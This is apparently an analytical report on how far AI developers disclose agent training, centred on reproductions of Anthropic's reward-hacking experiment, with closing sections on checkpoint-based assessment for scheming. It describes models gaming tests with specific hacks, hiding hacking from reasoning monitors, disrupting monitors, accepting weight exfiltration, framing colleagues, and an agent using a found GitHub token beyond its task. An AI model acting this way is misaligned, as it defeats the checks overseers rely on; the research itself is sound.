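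Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives o3 credit for one of the 29 items about data and computing power, because OpenAI names its web crawler and explains how sites can block it. The report marks many of the other items "Not disclosed", including which models generated synthetic training data and what instructions human contributors received. Those two details matter for safety because a model may pick up habits from the models and people that supply its examples.

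The index has limits as evidence about agents. None of its 34 items on training asks specifically about training environments, grader instructions or the weight of a safety reward. The nearest ones ask for the learning objective of each training stage and for code that lets others train the model, which only IBM had released. The scores also apply to models from the first half of 2025. (Anthropic did not submit a report, so the researchers collected its information themselves, with help from a search agent that ran on Claude 4.)

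Developers have since published more about how they train agents, mostly in prose. For example, OpenAI described the simulated user for GPT-5.3-Codex, and Anthropic described the environments it added for Mythos Preview. Outsiders can learn from these accounts what to imitate, but to repeat the training they would have to guess at most of the following.

| Missing item | Question it leaves open |
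|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | How did the model behave before this training began? |
| Training environments | Did the model practise on situations much like the published tests? |
| Reward and grader instructions | Did training favour safe conduct, or whatever the grader mistook for it? |
| Weight and timing of safety rewards | How much task success did the developer give up for safety, and did later training undo the lesson? |
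| Length of safety-training episodes | Did the model practise restraint over hundreds of tool calls, or over four? |
| Data mixture | Did the safety examples cause the improvement, or did a change in the rest of the data? |
| Filters on hacked trajectories | Did the filter remove reward hacks in general, or only the obvious ones? |
| Discarded runs | Does the method usually work, or did it work once in ten attempts? |

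An undisclosed training filter can greatly change what a result means. If a filter removes 900 of 1,000 hacked trajectories, the remaining 100 still earn full reward, and all of them are hacks the filter cannot recognise. The trained agent might then cheat less often but be harder to catch. An outsider who tested it with a similar filter would see only the drop in cheating.

Discarded runs raise the same problem as unpublished tests. A developer that trains ten versions and releases the one with the best safety scores will tend to overestimate how safe it is, because some of that version's lead is luck. Retesting it on new tasks would correct the estimate, but anyone who did not know about the other nine versions would still think the training method was more reliable than it is.

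### What open releases make possible

Publishing a model's weights does not solve this. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, announced its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the full weights by 27 July, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). Once they are released, anyone with enough hardware for the model's 2.8 trillion parameters can train it further. But the published weights already reflect the whole training process, and a comparison run has to start from a point before the ingredient being tested was added.

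A few developers also release materials from earlier in training. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on a family of models, describes reinforcement learning with two kinds of reward, one from programs that verify answers and the other from language models that judge them. The institute released the roughly 100,000 prompts it used, which cover mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, along with intermediate checkpoints.

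*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) uses 16 of these checkpoints to study whether reinforcement learning makes a model more inclined to seek things like power or self-preservation as a means to its goals. The researchers gave every checkpoint the same 76 tasks and system prompt, then had one language model score all the answers and a second check the scores. The study of o3's awareness of tests made similar comparisons, but OpenAI had to supply the checkpoints. With Olmo 3, a critic can rerun the comparison without asking anyone for access. Comparing checkpoints also takes much less compute than training a new model, but it can only link a change to a stretch of training, not to a specific part of it such as one dataset.

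The most detailed release for agents is *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. It covers six models and includes 380 checkpoints, the pretraining data, the training logs and the code. To make the largest model, the team used reinforcement learning to train five specialist models from the same checkpoint, then merged their weights.

Published rewards let a reader work out what the training favours. One specialist learned when to admit that it does not know. On a question that has an answer, it earns 1 for a correct reply, 0 for a wrong one and 0.25 for abstaining. On a question it should decline, it earns 1 for abstaining and 0 for any attempt. If the model believes that a question is answerable with probability *a*, and that it would then be right with probability *c*, the expected rewards are

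answering: *ac*

abstaining: 0.25*a* + (1 − *a*)

Because the team used equal numbers of the two types, a model that cannot tell them apart earns 0.625 on average by abstaining and at most 0.5 by answering. The training therefore favours abstaining unless the model has some sign that an answer exists. Nobody outside OpenAI can do the same calculation for GPT-5.3-Codex's safety reward.

The checkpoints also let readers see at which training step a score rose. On a measure of how well a model avoids making up answers, the score rose from 15.1 before reinforcement learning to 34.9 in the merged model. The specialist trained with a reward for abstaining scored only 20.8. The other 14 points appeared when the team merged it with the four other specialists, none of which was trained to abstain. Closed developers usually report only the equivalent of the first and last scores. A reader who had just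 those scores and knew about the reward would probably credit the reward for the whole gain.

In its training setup, the K2 Team put a GitHub access token on the isolated computers where its agents work. The token initially gave access to the team's private repositories by mistake, and agents could find the solutions to their tasks there. When the team later tested the finished model, the model accidentally deleted data it needed, found a GitHub token on the test machine, and used material from the benchmark's public repository to complete the task. The training mistake may have taught the model to look for such tokens, or any capable agent might have done the same. Someone could investigate this by repeating the reinforcement learning without the token. If a closed developer made the same mistake and did not disclose it, outsiders would not know to investigate it.

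The release is less useful for studying safety rewards, because none of the five specialists was trained for safety. The rewards include penalties of 0.05 to 0.3 for faulty tool calls, but these concern competence. The largest model refuses harmful requests very reliably in chat, yet as an agent it fully refused only 58 per cent of direct malicious requests. It fully refused 2.5 per cent when the malicious instructions were hidden in web pages, files or tool results. The K2 Team concludes that agentic safety depends more on the training recipe than on model size. The 32-billion-parameter model gave no usable help on 59.1 per cent of malicious tasks and the largest model gave none on 58.3 per cent, which partly supports that conclusion.

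That comparison is weaker than it looks. The smaller model had no reinforcement learning, so the two models were trained differently. It also completed fewer of the harmless tasks (67 per cent against 86), so some of its apparent restraint may be inability. But anyone who doubts the conclusion can run the tests on the largest model's checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, or retrain with an added safety reward.

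Even these releases do not allow an exact rerun of everything. The search specialist trained partly on live web results, which change. For the later stages of training, the K2 Team offers the programs that generated the data, so outsiders can repeat the method but will be using newly generated data. Some tasks came from commercial vendors, and Kimi K3 wrote many of the worked examples. Olmo 3 has smaller gaps. *Inherited, Not Invented* omits one released checkpoint from its timeline because the checkpoint's exact training step was undocumented. The Olmo team also chose between candidate models partly through informal "vibe-tests", which nobody can rerun.

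### Why companies keep training secret

Competition is the most obvious reason for withholding training details. Good training environments are expensive to build, and rivals could use published ones immediately. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies also hide their computing power because they see it as an advantage, that copyright lawsuits discourage them from describing their data, and that disclosing their models' risks could expose them to claims from people the models harm. These explanations are the researchers' interpretations, though they fit the pattern of scores.

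Companies often cite security when they withhold training details, and Wan and colleagues name Anthropic and Google among those that do. Security is a reasonable ground for withholding a starting checkpoint, since a powerful model without its safety training would be useful to criminals. It is also a reasonable ground for withholding the details of a monitor or filter, which an attacker could study for gaps.

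The least self-interested reason for withholding these details is that publication could spoil later training. Developers train new models on text from the internet, which would include any published grader instructions. Højmark and colleagues' experiment on o3 shows that the concern is plausible, although it used thousands of fictional documents, and a few real ones might have much less effect. Published answers can also spoil a test directly. In an audit of 500 successful attempts at a coding benchmark, the K2 Team found four in which its agent had downloaded the benchmark's solutions.

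These are strong reasons to withhold a starting checkpoint and fairly strong reasons to withhold environments and grader instructions. It is much harder to see how a rival or an attacker would benefit from learning that safety episodes had a median length of 12 tool calls, that the safety reward had a third of the weight of the task reward, or that the company discarded four runs before the one it released. Outside researchers could not do a comparison run with numbers like these, but they could answer some of the questions in the table above and rule out some explanations of a good result.

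IBM earned every point for disclosure about training and is still in business, which weakens the commercial argument for secrecy but does not refute it. Wan and colleagues infer from differences in companies' scores that secrecy is largely a company's own choice, which is true up to a point. But IBM risks less by publishing than a company with a leading model that rivals want to copy. IBM put the total cost of one of its Granite models at about $10 million, and it sells mainly to businesses that value documentation.

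### Whether open models or confidential review would be enough

Researchers can learn a lot by studying the same training methods on open models, so one could argue that nobody needs OpenAI's or Anthropic's materials. Several teams have tried this approach with an Anthropic reward-hacking experiment. Open models are also not hopelessly far behind. The largest K2-Horizon model passes 70 per cent of attempts at one demanding coding benchmark, compared with 80 per cent for Claude Fable 5.

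The same training method can have different effects on different models. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) compared reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers with a version that gives rewards at random, starting from various released checkpoints. Neither version improved an early Olmo 3 checkpoint much, but even random rewards improved the performance of later ones. Someone who tried only a late checkpoint could easily have attributed gains to rewarding correct answers when random rewards also produce them. The study concerned ability, not safety, but there is no obvious reason why safety rewards should be less sensitive to the starting point.

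If a safety reward reduced misconduct in ten open models of different sizes from different developers, it would be reasonable to expect it to help in a closed model too, though the size of the effect would be uncertain. A developer's claim that this reward explains its own agent's good behaviour would be plausible but untested.

The other objection is that a company can show its records to a few trusted assessors in confidence, as some have begun to do. This would address most worries about rivals, attackers and future training data. An assessor could count the discarded runs, read the grader's instructions and check whether the safety episodes resembled the published tests. Readers would have to trust the assessor, but that is easier than trusting what the company says about its own product.

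However, an assessor cannot inspect a comparison run that the company never did. Training a flagship model again without a safety measure takes money and computing time that the company would rather spend on its next model. But the company need not repeat all of the training. The K2 Team spent 13 days on the last stages of its largest model, after a much longer pretraining run that a comparison could reuse. A company could also do the comparison on a smaller model of its own, which would share more with the flagship than an outsider's open model does. Access to records would be much more useful if assessors could also request such runs.

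## Attempts to repeat a developer's reward-hacking experiment

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic let a model learn to cheat on coding tasks. Their paper, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, reported that the model then behaved badly in situations unrelated to coding. Outsiders cannot do this kind of experiment on a closed model.

Two outside groups have since tried the same idea on open-weight models. Both got their models to cheat. One group then found misalignment, mostly on a single test, and the other found almost none.

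### Emergent misalignment

The experiment built on a discovery from earlier in 2025, when Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of an assistant writing insecure code without warning the user. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the resulting models also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, although none of the examples contained such behaviour. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment, meaning that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly much more widely.

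Betley's team chose the bad examples and trained the model to imitate them. In reinforcement learning, a model can find reward hacks without being given examples. If emergent misalignment can start that way, an ordinary flaw in a company's scoring programs could damage a model's character without anyone intending it.

### How Anthropic's experiment worked

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) set out the steps of Anthropic's experiment, which they tried to repeat at AISI. MacDiarmid's team at Anthropic began with a base model and first taught it that certain hacks exist. One way to do this is synthetic document training, which Højmark and colleagues also used on o3. Here, the training documents are invented articles and papers that describe the hacks as facts. The other way is to describe the hacks in the prompt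 during reinforcement learning. Anthropic reportedly found it very hard to get Claude to discover the hacks without such help.

There were three hacks. A program can exit with the code that signals success before any test has run. It can return an object that evaluates as equal to whatever the test compares it with. Or it can add a configuration file that changes the test report to "passed". All three work on almost any problem, so a model that knows them can usually pass the tests without solving it.

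After training the model on the documents, the researchers trained it briefly on coding transcripts from an earlier production run, then used reinforcement learning in coding environments that Anthropic had used to train real products. These environments actually had the three weaknesses. The model learned to exploit them, and the researchers tested it on six evaluations.

| Evaluation | Situation | Misaligned response |
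|---|---|---|
| Goals | Someone asks the model what its goals are | Stating harmful goals |
| Betley questions | Open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world | Harmful or domineering answers |
| Alignment questions | Probing questions about oversight, autonomy and deception | Hostile or deceptive reasoning |
| Monitor disruption | An AI employee learns that its company will soon monitor its thoughts | Trying to undermine the monitor |
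| Exfiltration offer | A coded message offers to copy the model's weights out of the company | Running the command that accepts |
| Frame colleague | An AI trading assistant could gain a larger role by inventing a colleague's misconduct | Making the false accusation |

The first three evaluations are conversations, and the last three give the model a role and a task. The average of the six rates is the "malign generalisation score". *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, by Yudelson and Ivanov, says that Anthropic found strong misalignment across all its evaluations, including sabotage and cooperation with malicious users.

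Anthropic also reported that the documents alone did not raise the score. This matters for the causal claim because reading about cheating, rather than cheating itself, could otherwise explain the increase.

### Three remedies, and a gap between chat and agents

MacDiarmid and colleagues found three remedies. The most obvious is to prevent the hacking, since a model that never learns to cheat cannot generalise from cheating.

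In inoculation prompting, the developer leaves the hacks in place but tells the model during training that using them is acceptable. The model still learns to hack, but hacking no longer involves disobeying anyone, so learning it is less likely to make the model disobedient in general. In Anthropic's experiment this reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent, and the company has since begun to use it in training Claude.

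The remaining remedy is safety training after the hacking. When Anthropic applied reinforcement learning from human feedback with prompts that resembled ordinary chat, misalignment disappeared from the chat-like evaluations but persisted on agentic ones. Dubiński and colleagues report that up to 70 per cent of the original effect remained on some agentic evaluations. To use invented figures, a model that sabotaged no agentic tasks before learning to hack and 40 per cent afterwards might still sabotage 28 per cent after safety training, while passing every chat test. A more diverse set of safety-training prompts worked better.

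Anthropic's team could test the same model before and after a stage of training, so its finding concerns the effect of that stage. Other evidence of a gap between chat and agentic work, such as K2-Horizon's refusals, concerns how finished models behave. If Anthropic's finding holds generally, the share of safety training that involved tools is one of the most useful facts a company could publish about a safety-trained agent.

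### A reproduction with open models

Golechha and colleagues wanted to study how reward hacking leads to misalignment, but first had to find out whether the effect existed outside Anthropic. They lacked Claude's weights, Anthropic's environments and many details of the training, so they looked for the effect in four other models: Olmo 3 with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and gpt-oss with 20 and 120 billion.

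Olmo suited the purpose because the Allen Institute has released checkpoints from before any instruction training, which is roughly where Anthropic started. The team had to start from the finished release of gpt-oss, which had already been through OpenAI's training.

They generated about 70,000 synthetic documents with a public Anthropic tool and trained each model on them twice, for about 150 million tokens. Afterwards the models mentioned the specific hacks in 25 to 30 per cent of answers to general questions about reward hacking, compared with 0 to 7 per cent for the original models. After a short course of instruction training, the models practised on competition programming problems. The team had made these problems vulnerable to the same three hacks and filtered them until Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5 per cent. The reward for passing the tests was four times the reward for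 writing the reasoning in the right format.

In the version with prompts, the team described the hacks and asked the models not to use them. All four models learned to use them anyway under most settings. In the version with documents, both Olmo models learned to hack, but both gpt-oss models failed to. A configuration error also led the team to run a version that combined documents and prompts, in which all four learned to hack.

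Misalignment was much less regular. The table gives its rates, in per cent, for the four document runs that learned to hack and two of the prompted runs with the most serious misconduct.

| Run | Betley questions | Alignment questions | Monitor disruption | Frame colleague | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, documents, run 1 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 4 | 65 | 12.8 |
| Olmo 7B, documents, run 2 | 3.5 | 7.5 | 10 | 39 | 10.0 |
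| Olmo 32B, documents, run 1 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 9 | 25 | 6.3 |
| Olmo 32B, documents, run 2 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 15 | 15 | 5.7 |
| Olmo 32B, prompted | 1.2 | 3 | 7 | 27 | 6.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b, prompted | 1.3 | 1 | 18 | 4 | 4.1 |

### One test supplies most of the score

Golechha and colleagues state that they removed two of Anthropic's six evaluations from their metrics, yet every average in their tables fits a division by six, as if each model had scored zero on the missing two. The four rates in the top row, for example, add up to 77. Dividing by four would give an average of 19.3 per cent, but the reported average is 12.8 per cent, which is 77 divided by six.

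The choice of divisor changes the headline figure but not each test's share of it. Framing the colleague accounts for 65 of the 77 points, or 84 per cent. On the other three tests the same model averaged 4 per cent. This looks more like a model that will frame a colleague in one particular story than one that has become misaligned in general, though such framing would still be harmful in a real trading firm. The team warns that the average is a poor measure unless misalignment rises on all the tests together.

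The two Olmo 7B document runs differed only in their random seed, yet their rates of framing were 65 and 39 per cent.

The team had good reasons for dropping the two evaluations. Open models often answer the goals question by saying that they have no goals, which Anthropic's grader counted as misaligned. The exfiltration offer is in a simple cipher that most of the open models could not decode, so they scored zero for lack of skill. The remaining graders had scored confused or garbled answers as malicious, so the team replaced them with Claude Opus 4.6 and a strict definition of misalignment. The new grader is probably better for small models, but it makes AISI's percentages not directly comparable with Anthropic's.

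### Was the hacking to blame?

To isolate the effect of hacking, Golechha and colleagues trained comparison models in the same environments with the hacks disabled. Olmo 32B was significantly more misaligned when it had learned to hack than when it had not. The evidence from the striking Olmo 7B run is weaker, because its comparison model also became more misaligned.

AISI also found, unlike Anthropic, that training on the documents could raise misalignment before any reinforcement learning. The score rose significantly in Olmo 32B and gpt-oss-120b but not in the two smaller models. AISI's result may differ from Anthropic's because AISI trained only on the documents, 70,000 articles about cheating, whereas Anthropic also tried mixing documents with ordinary text in various proportions. AISI lists the lack of ordinary text among the unrealistic features of its setup.

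One of the prompted runs is also hard to reconcile with the idea that hacking causes misalignment. A reader asked why Olmo 7B seemed not to have learned to hack under one setting, and the team confirmed that it had not. Yet the published table includes a run with that model and setting in which the model framed the colleague 18 per cent of the time, the same rate as in a run with another setting. If this is the run the reader meant, hacking cannot explain the model's misconduct. But an appendix describes similar hacking rates under both settings, so the table may refer to a different run.

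Readers can ask these questions only because the team published its environments, documents, settings, transcripts and many checkpoints. It did not publish the training code, which depends on AISI's internal systems, but it provided instructions for using a public library instead. Readers have already used the material. One deleted the reasoning from 20 of a checkpoint's attempts and found that the checkpoint still hacked in all 20. Another, who was repeating the experiment, reported that Olmo 7B hacked every time under the setting where AISI's Olmo 7B had not learned to hack.

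The reproduction is less independent of Anthropic than its authorship suggests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote most of the code, ran most of the experiments and graded the misalignment tests. MacDiarmid and his colleague Evan Hubinger gave advice at the start. That help probably made the reproduction more faithful, but if Claude tends to overlook some problems, that could affect the result.

### The penalty for drifting

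Golechha and colleagues also stumbled on a training detail that changed the outcome. Developers often add a penalty to reinforcement learning to stop the model from moving too far from its starting point. Let *π* be the probability that the model in training gives to the next token, and *π*₀ the probability that the starting model would have given it. The penalty acts roughly like an extra reward on each token of

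−*β* ln(*π* / *π*₀)

where *β* sets the strength. A token that the trained model likes much more than the starting model did therefore costs something.

Suppose the model's reasoning includes 20 tokens about cheating, each with a probability of 0.5 now and 0.005 at the start of training. With *β* at 0.02, the penalty is about 0.09 per token, or 1.8 in total. These probabilities are invented, and the sum ignores how real training averages over tokens. Passing the tests adds 4 to the reward, which outweighs the penalty if the model needs the passage to work out the hack. If it can produce the hack from memory, it gets a higher reward by leaving the passage out.

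With the penalty, Olmo 32B still hacked, but its written reasoning described an honest attempt at the task. In June 2026 UK AISI repeated the comparison with three seeds and got the same pattern each time. The Chinese model Qwen 2.5 32B already hid its hacking in about 70 per cent of cases without the penalty, and in nearly all cases with it. Applying the penalty only to the final code, not the reasoning, roughly halved the hidden hacking.

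Models whose reasoning openly described the hacks had about three times the misalignment rate of those whose reasoning did not. This held whether the team had removed the penalty or had kept it and rewarded honest reasoning. UK AISI suspects that a model internalises cheating more when it reasons through it than when it has memorised a trick. If so, a developer could have to choose between a model that is easier to monitor and one whose cheating spreads less to its other behaviour. The evidence comes from a few runs with three simple hacks, and in the earlier experiment with Olmo 7B the average misalignment rate was about 4 per cent with or without the penalty.

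Nobody outside the leading companies knows whether they use such a penalty, or how strong it is. So an outsider who copied every published step of Anthropic's experiment could still get a different amount of misalignment because the strength of the penalty differed. UK AISI argues that companies that say they put no direct pressure on their models' reasoning should also report indirect pressure of this kind.

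### Hacking without the documents

Yudelson and Ivanov, who did this work in the MATS research fellowship, trained Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b in a varied set of flawed coding environments, some adapted from existing benchmarks and others built for the purpose. They left out the documents, used no drift penalty, gave the models no description of the hacks, and waited for the models to find the flaws.

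Gpt-oss-120b and Kimi both found reward hacks fairly easily. They overwrote tests, copied the expected answers and did long calculations before the timer started. In one environment, designed so that no single trick would always work, gpt-oss-120b replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. It often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating, whereas Kimi never announced its intentions.

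The reward hacking carried over to some new situations, including a chess test in which a model can win by tampering with the game, but less well than the researchers had expected. In unfamiliar environments, the models often tried the first trick they found and then gave up, even when a better one was easy to find.

Apart from the cheating, the models' behaviour hardly changed. Both models scored about zero on Anthropic's six evaluations before and after training, except that Kimi sometimes disrupted the monitor, which it had also done before training. On the Betley questions, misalignment rates were around 1 per cent. An audit of gpt-oss-120b with Petri found no significant differences. Yudelson and Ivanov also tried to provoke misalignment by telling the models, in lurid terms, never to hack while continuing to reward them for it. Hacking fell briefly and then rose again, but the evaluation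 scores did not change.

This is a well-designed attempt with a clear negative result, but the training had problems. Kimi was hard to train, and gpt-oss-120b began to produce random tokens in some attempts near the end of its run. The researchers discarded that part of the run, but they admit the underlying fault may have affected earlier checkpoints. They also think longer or better-tuned training might have had more effect.

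Outsiders can test the trained models, which are public, but cannot freely repeat the training. Yudelson and Ivanov share the full environment code only on request, because they worry that companies might train on public environments without checking them and so teach their own models to cheat. This precaution is sensible, but it leaves sceptics with nearly the same problem as Anthropic's production environments do, although sceptics can at least ask the two researchers for the code.

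Ryan Greenblatt, who mentored the project, also co-wrote Anthropic's paper. The project failed to find what the paper had found, so it is hard to argue that this connection biased the project's result in the paper's favour.

OpenAI has a smaller negative result from its own training. In a study of metagaming, OpenAI and Apollo researchers ran the goals and Betley questions on o3's capability checkpoints and found no misaligned behaviour. But OpenAI also reports that successful reward hacking was very rare in that part of training, so there was little hacking from which misalignment could have emerged. Both tests are also conversational, and the Olmo models scored low on the Betley questions even though they misbehaved elsewhere.

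### Does inoculation work elsewhere?

AISI's team tested inoculation prompting on Olmo 7B in six training runs, with prompts that ranged from forbidding hacks to requesting them. The prompts that allowed hacking produced the highest rates of disrupting the monitor and framing the colleague, the opposite of Anthropic's finding. When a reader pointed this out, the team replied that the rates were too low and the error bars too wide to conclude much. The runs produced so little misalignment that they could hardly have shown that inoculation prompting prevents it.

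Dubiński and colleagues produced more misalignment by fine-tuning on bad examples. Inoculation suppressed it on ordinary questions, but it came back when the prompt resembled the one used in training. They call this conditional misalignment. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions under a prompt that asked for wrong answers. The model seemed aligned without such a prompt. When they restored the training prompt, it gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 21.6 per cent of the time if another model had written the training examples, and 11.6 per cent if GPT-4.1 had written them itself.

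In reinforcement learning a model always learns from its own attempts, so the lower figure is more relevant to Anthropic. Written reasoning also helped. When DeepSeek-V3.1 learned from examples that included reasoning, the rate under the training prompt was 3.1 per cent, compared with 18.4 per cent in an earlier experiment without reasoning. Anthropic's models reason throughout training, so both results suggest that inoculation works better in Anthropic's training than in most of these experiments.

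These results do not show that inoculation prompting removes the problem. As Dubiński and colleagues point out, Anthropic's tests did not include the inoculation prompt, so they could have missed misalignment that appears only when the prompt contains something similar. A user who tells a coding agent that any method of passing the tests is fine might unknowingly trigger it.

The same worry applies to Yudelson and Ivanov's clean result. One reader asked whether they had tried prompts like those used in training. The question matters because such prompts can reveal misalignment that ordinary questions miss. When 20 per cent of GPT-4o's training examples contained insecure code and the rest were harmless, it gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 22.3 per cent of its answers were misaligned when it was asked to format them as Python code.

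### Has anyone retested the safety-training finding?

No outside group appears to have repeated Anthropic's most important result for agents, which is that chat-style safety training removed misalignment in chat but left much of it in agentic tasks. AISI's team did no safety training after the reward hacking, and neither did Yudelson and Ivanov, who found no broad misalignment to remove.

The closest attempt is another experiment by Dubiński and colleagues. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code until it was broadly misaligned, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. Afterwards, it gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the prompt asked for the answer in a code template, 0.41 per cent of answers were misaligned, about ten times higher than without the template.

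The direction agrees with Anthropic's finding, but the effect is tiny. The 0.41 per cent is about 10 of 2,400 answers (eight questions, 100 answers to each, three training runs), and the misaligned answers came from only two of the questions. The model also only answered questions, with no tools and nothing to sabotage. The experiment supports the idea that safety training may not carry over to situations unlike its examples, but it gives little evidence about how much of an agent's misalignment would remain after such training.

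A better test is possible with public materials. Researchers could give chat-style safety training to the Olmo 7B checkpoint that framed its colleague in 65 per cent of runs, then measure how often it still did so. They could give a second copy the same amount of safety training with agentic examples included. However, the checkpoint already behaved fairly well in conversation, with misalignment rates of 2.5 and 5.5 per cent, so the training would have little misalignment in chat to remove. A full retest needs a model that misbehaves badly in both chat and agentic tasks, and so far only Anthropic has reported producing one through reinforcement learning.

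### Why the results differ

The outside results count against the broader claim that a model which learns to hack will usually become misaligned, but none of them shows that Anthropic was wrong about its own model. Several differences between the experiments could explain why the results differ, and for each one, undisclosed information would do much to settle whether it does.

| Possible explanation | Undisclosed detail that would help most |
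|---|---|
| Claude differs from the open models | The checkpoint Anthropic started from |
| Earlier safety training protected gpt-oss and Kimi | Checkpoints of those models from before it |
| The documents meant something different to Claude | What Claude's pretraining data said about cheating and AI |
| Anthropic's environments teach a more general lesson | The environments, or at least their number and variety |
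| The open models were too small or had too little training | The size of Anthropic's model and the length of its training |
| Failed attempts went unpublished | How many attempts each group made, and what they found |

The choice of model probably matters. When AISI's team fine-tuned Olmo 32B on insecure code, the standard way of causing emergent misalignment, its score rose by only about 4 percentage points, so Olmo may be hard to corrupt this way. Golechha and colleagues suggest that cheating is less strongly associated with bad character in open models than in Claude, or that open models have a weaker self-concept. A model with a weak self-concept might learn a bad behavior without coming to represent itself as bad. But a simple difference between models cannot fully explain the results, since Yudelson and Ivanov found that both Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b become misaligned after fine-tuning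 on bad examples.

Earlier safety training could explain most of the pattern. The Olmo models started with almost none and had the highest scores, while gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI had already safety-trained, changed little in AISI's prompted runs and became less misaligned in the accidental combination. One reader of Yudelson and Ivanov's post proposed that safety training during reinforcement learning had taught Kimi and gpt-oss to treat cheating at tests as separate from being malicious. The main exception, gpt-oss-20b, disrupted the monitor in 18 per cent of runs despite OpenAI's safety training. Outsiders could test this explanation without any company's help by running the experiment on Olmo checkpoints from before and after the later stages of training.

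The documents are a weaker explanation. They might lead a model to group separate tricks under one idea, "reward hacking", that has a reputation, and Yudelson and Ivanov's models were never given them. However, Anthropic also found misalignment when it used prompts instead of the documents, and AISI did too, to a lesser extent. At most, then, a model may need to be told in some way that what it is doing counts as hacking.

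The two outside groups tend towards opposite views on how variety in the environments affects misalignment. Golechha's team suspects that three simple hacks are too easy to memorise, and that a greater variety would force a model to learn a general habit of cheating and so become more misaligned. Yudelson and Ivanov used a greater variety and got less misalignment. They wonder whether repeating a few hacks might encourage a model to see itself as a cheat, while many different hacks only teach it a set of techniques. They also doubt that their environments were more diverse than Anthropic's, though only Anthropic can make that comparison. If they were not more diverse, variety cannot explain the difference.

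Model size alone is a poor explanation for the results, because Kimi K2.5 is far larger than any model AISI trained and did not show the effect. The amount and quality of training may matter more. Kimi learned reward hacking less thoroughly than gpt-oss-120b did, and neither group could afford as many long training runs as a large company can.

The unpublished failures are the hardest to assess. A commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's post wrote that several people, some of them before Anthropic's paper, had tried to cause emergent misalignment by teaching models to reward hack, and hadn't published because it didn't work. Another commenter mentioned their own unpublished results, which suggested little misalignment in models that already reason. These are only forum comments, but they are believable, because researchers are less likely to publish a finding that a model learned to cheat at coding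 and otherwise stayed the same.

As with a company's unpublished tests, the missing results could badly mislead readers. If the experiment works for three of twelve groups, and all three publish but only one of the other nine does, readers see three successes in four attempts. Those successes would still be real, and Anthropic's result could be sound for its model but unusual.

Anthropic could settle much of this by training its original starting checkpoint in AISI's public environments, which wouldn't require releasing anything secret. If Claude became broadly misaligned there, Anthropic's production environments could not be the main reason for the difference, and the next step would be to examine the model and its earlier training. If Claude learned to cheat but otherwise stayed much the same, the production environments would be the obvious thing to investigate.

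## Assessors given access to training records

Nobody outside Anthropic can make it retrain Claude in AISI's environments, but a developer can show a few outsiders how it trained a model without releasing anything to the public. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations that will send embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a company with access to its internal systems and records. METR and Redwood Research had tried this at OpenAI for three weeks that summer, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

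### Why evaluators want to see the training

Apollo Research argued in May 2026 that evaluation awareness can undermine the evidence from outside tests, and that evaluators therefore need deeper access to models.

In July Apollo Research made a more specific argument about checkpoints. A scheming model escapes detection only if it is good at acting covertly and its reasoning doesn't reveal the scheming. Most testing before release covers only the final checkpoint, which may be the one version that meets both conditions.

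Apollo proposes training-run assessments, in which evaluators also examine checkpoints from earlier in the run, to catch behavior that a model later learns to hide. Suppose a model acquires a harmful goal a third of the way through its training. At first it tampers with a monitor and leaves obvious traces. Later it covers its tracks but still writes out its plan, and by the end it hides both. A tester with only the last checkpoint would find nothing, but one who also had the earlier checkpoints could notice the traces or the written plan.

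OpenAI found that Astra's ability to control what appears in its written reasoning grew during reinforcement learning, so its earlier checkpoints may have been easier to read. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions during its training that advised later versions of itself to hide errors from the user.

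Apollo accepts that a model could also learn to hide before it had anything to hide. No checkpoint would then reveal the problem, and examining the whole run would be no better than testing the final model. Apollo considers training-run assessments necessary only if scheming is substantially easier to detect during training than at the end. It plausibly is, but the evidence so far comes from a few models.

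### What each kind of access makes testable

Evaluators have black-box access to a model if they can only send it prompts and read its responses. With white-box access they can also examine or change its internal workings. Grey-box access is any level in between, such as permission to read the model's hidden reasoning. Researchers who want to standardise access also consider how much the company tells evaluators about its training data, safeguards and internal tests, and how much time it gives them. That time currently ranges from none before release to more than 20 business days.

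An evaluator with white-box access could know everything about a finished model's internal workings and still not know how training produced them.

| What the outsider can use | What the outsider can test |
|---|---|
| The released product | How the product behaves |
| The model without filters, and its full reasoning | How the model itself behaves, and whether its reasoning reveals misconduct |
| The final model's weights | How the model works internally, and how it responds to further training |
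| Checkpoints, training trajectories and rewards | When a behaviour appeared, and whether training rewarded it |
| The means to train the model again | Whether a particular ingredient caused the behaviour |

A causal claim about training can be fully tested only in the last row, because the test needs a comparison run. Training records can still be strong evidence against such a claim. For instance, if checkpoints showed that GPT-5.3-Codex already preserved users' edits before OpenAI introduced its simulated user, the simulated user could not have been the original reason for that behavior.

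Assurance is separate from access. The proposed AI Assurance Levels range from a time-limited audit (AAL-1) to continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor (AAL-4). Higher levels would make it harder for a company to pass off altered or incomplete records as the full history. But even a perfect AAL-4 audit could not settle a causal claim if nobody had done the comparison run. The November agreements seem closest to AAL-1, since they cover limited pilots and the assessors depend on what OpenAI gives them.

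### OpenAI's four agreements

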